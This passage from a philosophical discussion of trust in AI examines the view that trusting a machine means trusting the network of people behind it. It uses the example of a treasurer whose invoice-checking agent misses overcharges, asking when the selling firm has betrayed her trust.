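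Caltagirone and colleagues deny that we can extend trust from institutions to machines just because institutions aren't individual people either. They point out that institutions consist of people, whereas machines only have people behind them. They think someone who says she trusts a machine is really trusting a network that includes the machine, its designers, its producers and its regulators. They would like the law to define trustworthy AI in terms of everyone involved in making it and supplying its information. They also think new rules should focus on how reliable AI is, rather than on how to make people trust it more.

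Their view fits how people make and use AI, but it can leave unclear who has let the treasurer down. The company that trained the language model, the firm that turned it into an invoice checker and the regulator that approved it could each say that she was relying on somebody else. A network doesn't respond to her unless some of the people in it do. It would help if each of them said publicly what she could count on them for.

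Suppose the agent misses an overcharge because it skips parts of long lists, and the firm knew this when it sold her the agent. Then people at the firm who knew that customers were counting on them have betrayed her trust. If they had tested the agent properly and warned her about the faults they couldn't remove, she might still have lost the money, but she could hardly accuse them of betrayal.
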